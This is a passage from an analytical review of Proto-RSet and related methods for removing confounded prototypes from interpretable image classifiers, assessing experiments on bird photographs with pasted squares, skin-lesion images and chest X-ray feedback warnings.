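Participants also knew what to look for, because the instructions described the confounder. The study is good evidence that laypeople can delete prototypes once somebody has identified the problem. It doesn't show that they would have noticed the problem unprompted, the task at which saliency maps had failed in the experiments by Adebayo and colleagues. To find an unknown confounder, an auditor would have to judge whether each prototype makes sense, which would take longer than 1.3 seconds.

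Participants deleted 80.8 prototypes on average, three times the number of clear cases (27), so at least two-thirds of the deleted prototypes were not clear cases. Many of these probably showed part of a square. But the researchers counted a deletion as a mistake only if the prototype came from a photograph without a square, so a participant could delete a prototype of a bird's head without penalty if the photograph also contained a square.

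### Accuracy on photographs without squares

The validation and test photographs contained no squares. This is the right choice for measuring how well a network recognises birds, but it makes the small changes in accuracy harder to interpret.

A prototype that only detects squares has little to match in a photograph without squares. Deleting it should make little difference to how the network classifies that photograph, whether or not the network relied on the prototype during training. The steady accuracy with Proto-RSet shows that the deletions did no harm, but it isn't evidence that they reduced the network's reliance on squares.

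Nauta and colleagues ran a more informative test by pasting coloured patches into photographs of malignant lesions. An equivalent test for the birds, which Donnelly and colleagues do not report, would give each test photograph the coloured square used for a different species and check whether the model classifies by the bird or by the colour.

Plain deletion still lowered accuracy by 6.4 points on photographs without squares. Either the participants deleted some prototypes that recognised birds, or removing weights from only some species unbalanced the species' scores. Refitting recovered most of the lost accuracy in both cases.

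The edited networks also got no better at recognising birds. If a network learns too little about birds because squares are easier to learn, a full repair should raise its accuracy on photographs without squares, as ProtoPDebug did in its own experiment. In the comparison with Proto-RSet, ProtoPDebug's average gain of 0.8 points is indistinguishable from zero. The standard deviation is large, so some runs must have gained several points and others lost as many. ProtoPDebug can move prototypes to new features, with unpredictable results, while Proto-RSet can only redistribute weight among existing prototypes.

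### What was left after the deletions

Donnelly and colleagues also counted the confounded prototypes that remained. They randomly picked one participant who had found all 27 clear cases, applied this person's feedback with both methods and inspected the resulting networks. They counted a prototype as confounded if a square filled more than half of its box. Seven confounded prototypes remained with Proto-RSet and 21 with ProtoPDebug.

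The participant had missed those seven prototypes, so Proto-RSet did what the participant asked. Proto-RSet has an advantage here because a weight fixed at zero stays at zero, whereas ProtoPDebug's penalty only discourages a match.

The comparison is still weak evidence for a ratio of three to one, because it rests on the researchers' own inspection of the boxes and on a single participant, whom they chose from the most successful. ProtoPDebug also had only one round of feedback, though its developers designed it for several. Further rounds would probably have removed some of the 21 prototypes, as they did in the experiment with natural backgrounds. Each round would have taken about an hour and a half of computing.

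The paper also gives the counts as 0.5 and 6.3 per cent of each network's prototypes, which makes the difference look twelvefold. The raw counts are the fairer comparison, because the percentages imply that the ProtoPDebug network had only about 330 prototypes and the Proto-RSet network about 1,400.

Neither count includes prototypes that respond to a square without showing it. Proto-RSet does not change the features, so a prototype that shows a head or a wing may still respond to a nearby square through its wide receptive field, and nobody would delete it.

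Two signs suggest that the edited network may still have used the squares. First, 100 species had squares, but only 27 prototypes clearly showed them. If the network used the squares for most of these species, it must have done so partly through prototypes that looked harmless or mixed. Second, Proto-RSet only accepts weightings whose estimated loss on the training photographs, squares included, stays within a limit, which was 1.2 times the best loss in this study. If it accepted all the deletions, the edited network still classified those photographs almost as well as before. Perhaps it never needed the deleted prototypes, or perhaps others still picked up the squares. Testing with swapped squares would have distinguished between these explanations.

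Splitting mixed prototypes before the deletion, with the procedure by Michalski and colleagues, wouldn't help with a confounder that nobody can see.

### A refused deletion in a skin-lesion network

Donnelly and colleagues also edited a network that uses 21 prototypes to sort photographs of skin lesions into seven categories. The researchers, who were not skin specialists, found ten prototypes that either did not focus on the lesion or duplicated another prototype. Proto-RSet deleted nine of them, and test accuracy rose from 70.4 to 71.0 per cent.

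The method refused to delete the tenth prototype, which seemed to be confounded. To check this, the researchers removed it by hand, computed a new set of models from the remaining prototypes and repeated the other nine deletions. Accuracy fell to 57.9 per cent, which confirmed the method's warning of a large loss. A developer using plain deletion would not have received that warning.

Donnelly and colleagues accurately describe the deletion as a constraint that the data strongly contradict, but the data may be flawed. If a confounder is the main feature separating the classes in the training photographs, the prototype that detects it is indispensable. Test photographs from the same source contain the same confounder, so accuracy on them would also fall after the deletion. The same drop to 57.9 per cent could therefore occur whether the prototype detected a real sign of disease near the edge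 of a lesion or a habit of the clinic that took the photographs.

Proto-RSet limits the training loss to a multiple of the best loss, which makes it more likely to refuse to remove strong confounders. Suppose a network reaches a training loss of 0.05 with a confounder, and the best it could reach without it is 0.30. A limit of 1.1 times the best loss is then 0.055, which no weighting without the confounder can meet. The researchers recognised this problem in the bird experiment, where they raised the limit to 1.2 times the best loss because training loss had become a less accurate guide to performance. A developer who suspects a confounder could raise the limit much further, but it would then do little to prevent harmful deletions.

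Whether Proto-RSet can delete a prototype also depends on which other prototypes are available. In the appendix, Donnelly and colleagues added 25 new prototypes, taken from random patches of the training photographs, and recomputed the set. Nine of the new prototypes showed mainly background. This time Proto-RSet deleted all ten original targets and these nine, and the network with the remaining 27 prototypes had the same test accuracy as the original network.

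So the refused prototype was replaceable after all. Adding random patches is quick because it requires no retraining of the features, and it preserves the feedback a person has already given. Like deletion, however, it can miss a confounder. The new patches contain the same features as the old ones, and the refitting selects whatever helps on the training photographs. One of the 16 new patches the researchers kept may have carried the same confounder in a less obvious form. To find out, they would have needed photographs from another clinic or with the suspicious area covered.

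### Choosing between deletion and retraining

Deletion works best when the network has already learned enough about the object itself. This was true for the ISIC photographs because half of the benign lesions appeared without coloured patches. It was not always true for the two-prototype networks in the experiments by Bontempelli and colleagues, and when it wasn't, only retraining could have produced a useful prototype.

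Retraining is slower and can bring the confounder back, but it can also change what the network looks for. Deletion is fast and permanent, so it is a reasonable first attempt. If the edited network does well on photographs in which the confounder is absent or appears with the wrong class, retraining is unnecessary. Such photographs would also be the best data for refitting the last layer, as Nauta and colleagues suggest, because the loss would no longer reward reliance on the confounder. Proto-RSet could use them in place of the original training set with no change to its mathematics. No published experiment has tested this.

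P-ClArC also repairs a network without retraining it, but changes the features instead of the weights. It estimates the direction in feature space that corresponds to a confounder and removes it from the features of every image. This would also remove the confounder where it affects prototypes that look harmless. But as the *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* points out, the method also affects images without the confounder, and it can remove useful information if the confounder's direction overlaps with that of a valid feature. It also applies to all classes at once, although a feature can be a confounder for one class and valid evidence for another. Deleting prototypes from a ProtoPNet avoids this last problem because each prototype belongs to one class.

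Later work has taken up the idea of warning people about their own corrections. In *GRAPE*, Khanbayov, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) built a prototype network for chest X-rays that lets a doctor draw a box and name the finding inside it. Before applying the feedback, the program averages each finding's similarity scores inside the box. It warns the doctor if another finding's average is more than 0.05 higher than that of the named finding. For example, it warns a doctor who marks a box as active tuberculosis if that finding averages 0.30 and an old, healed infection averages 0.38.

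The check caught 85 per cent of simulated wrong annotations at a favourable setting, but far fewer when Khanbayov and colleagues limited false alarms to a level a clinic might tolerate. As with a refused deletion, a warning shows only that the person and the network disagree. On X-rays with active tuberculosis, the network's strongest prototype response fell inside the marked lesion only about 12 per cent of the time, so a doctor would often have good reason to overrule the network.

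No later study seems to have repeated the Proto-RSet experiment with a natural confounder or with participants who didn't know what to look for.
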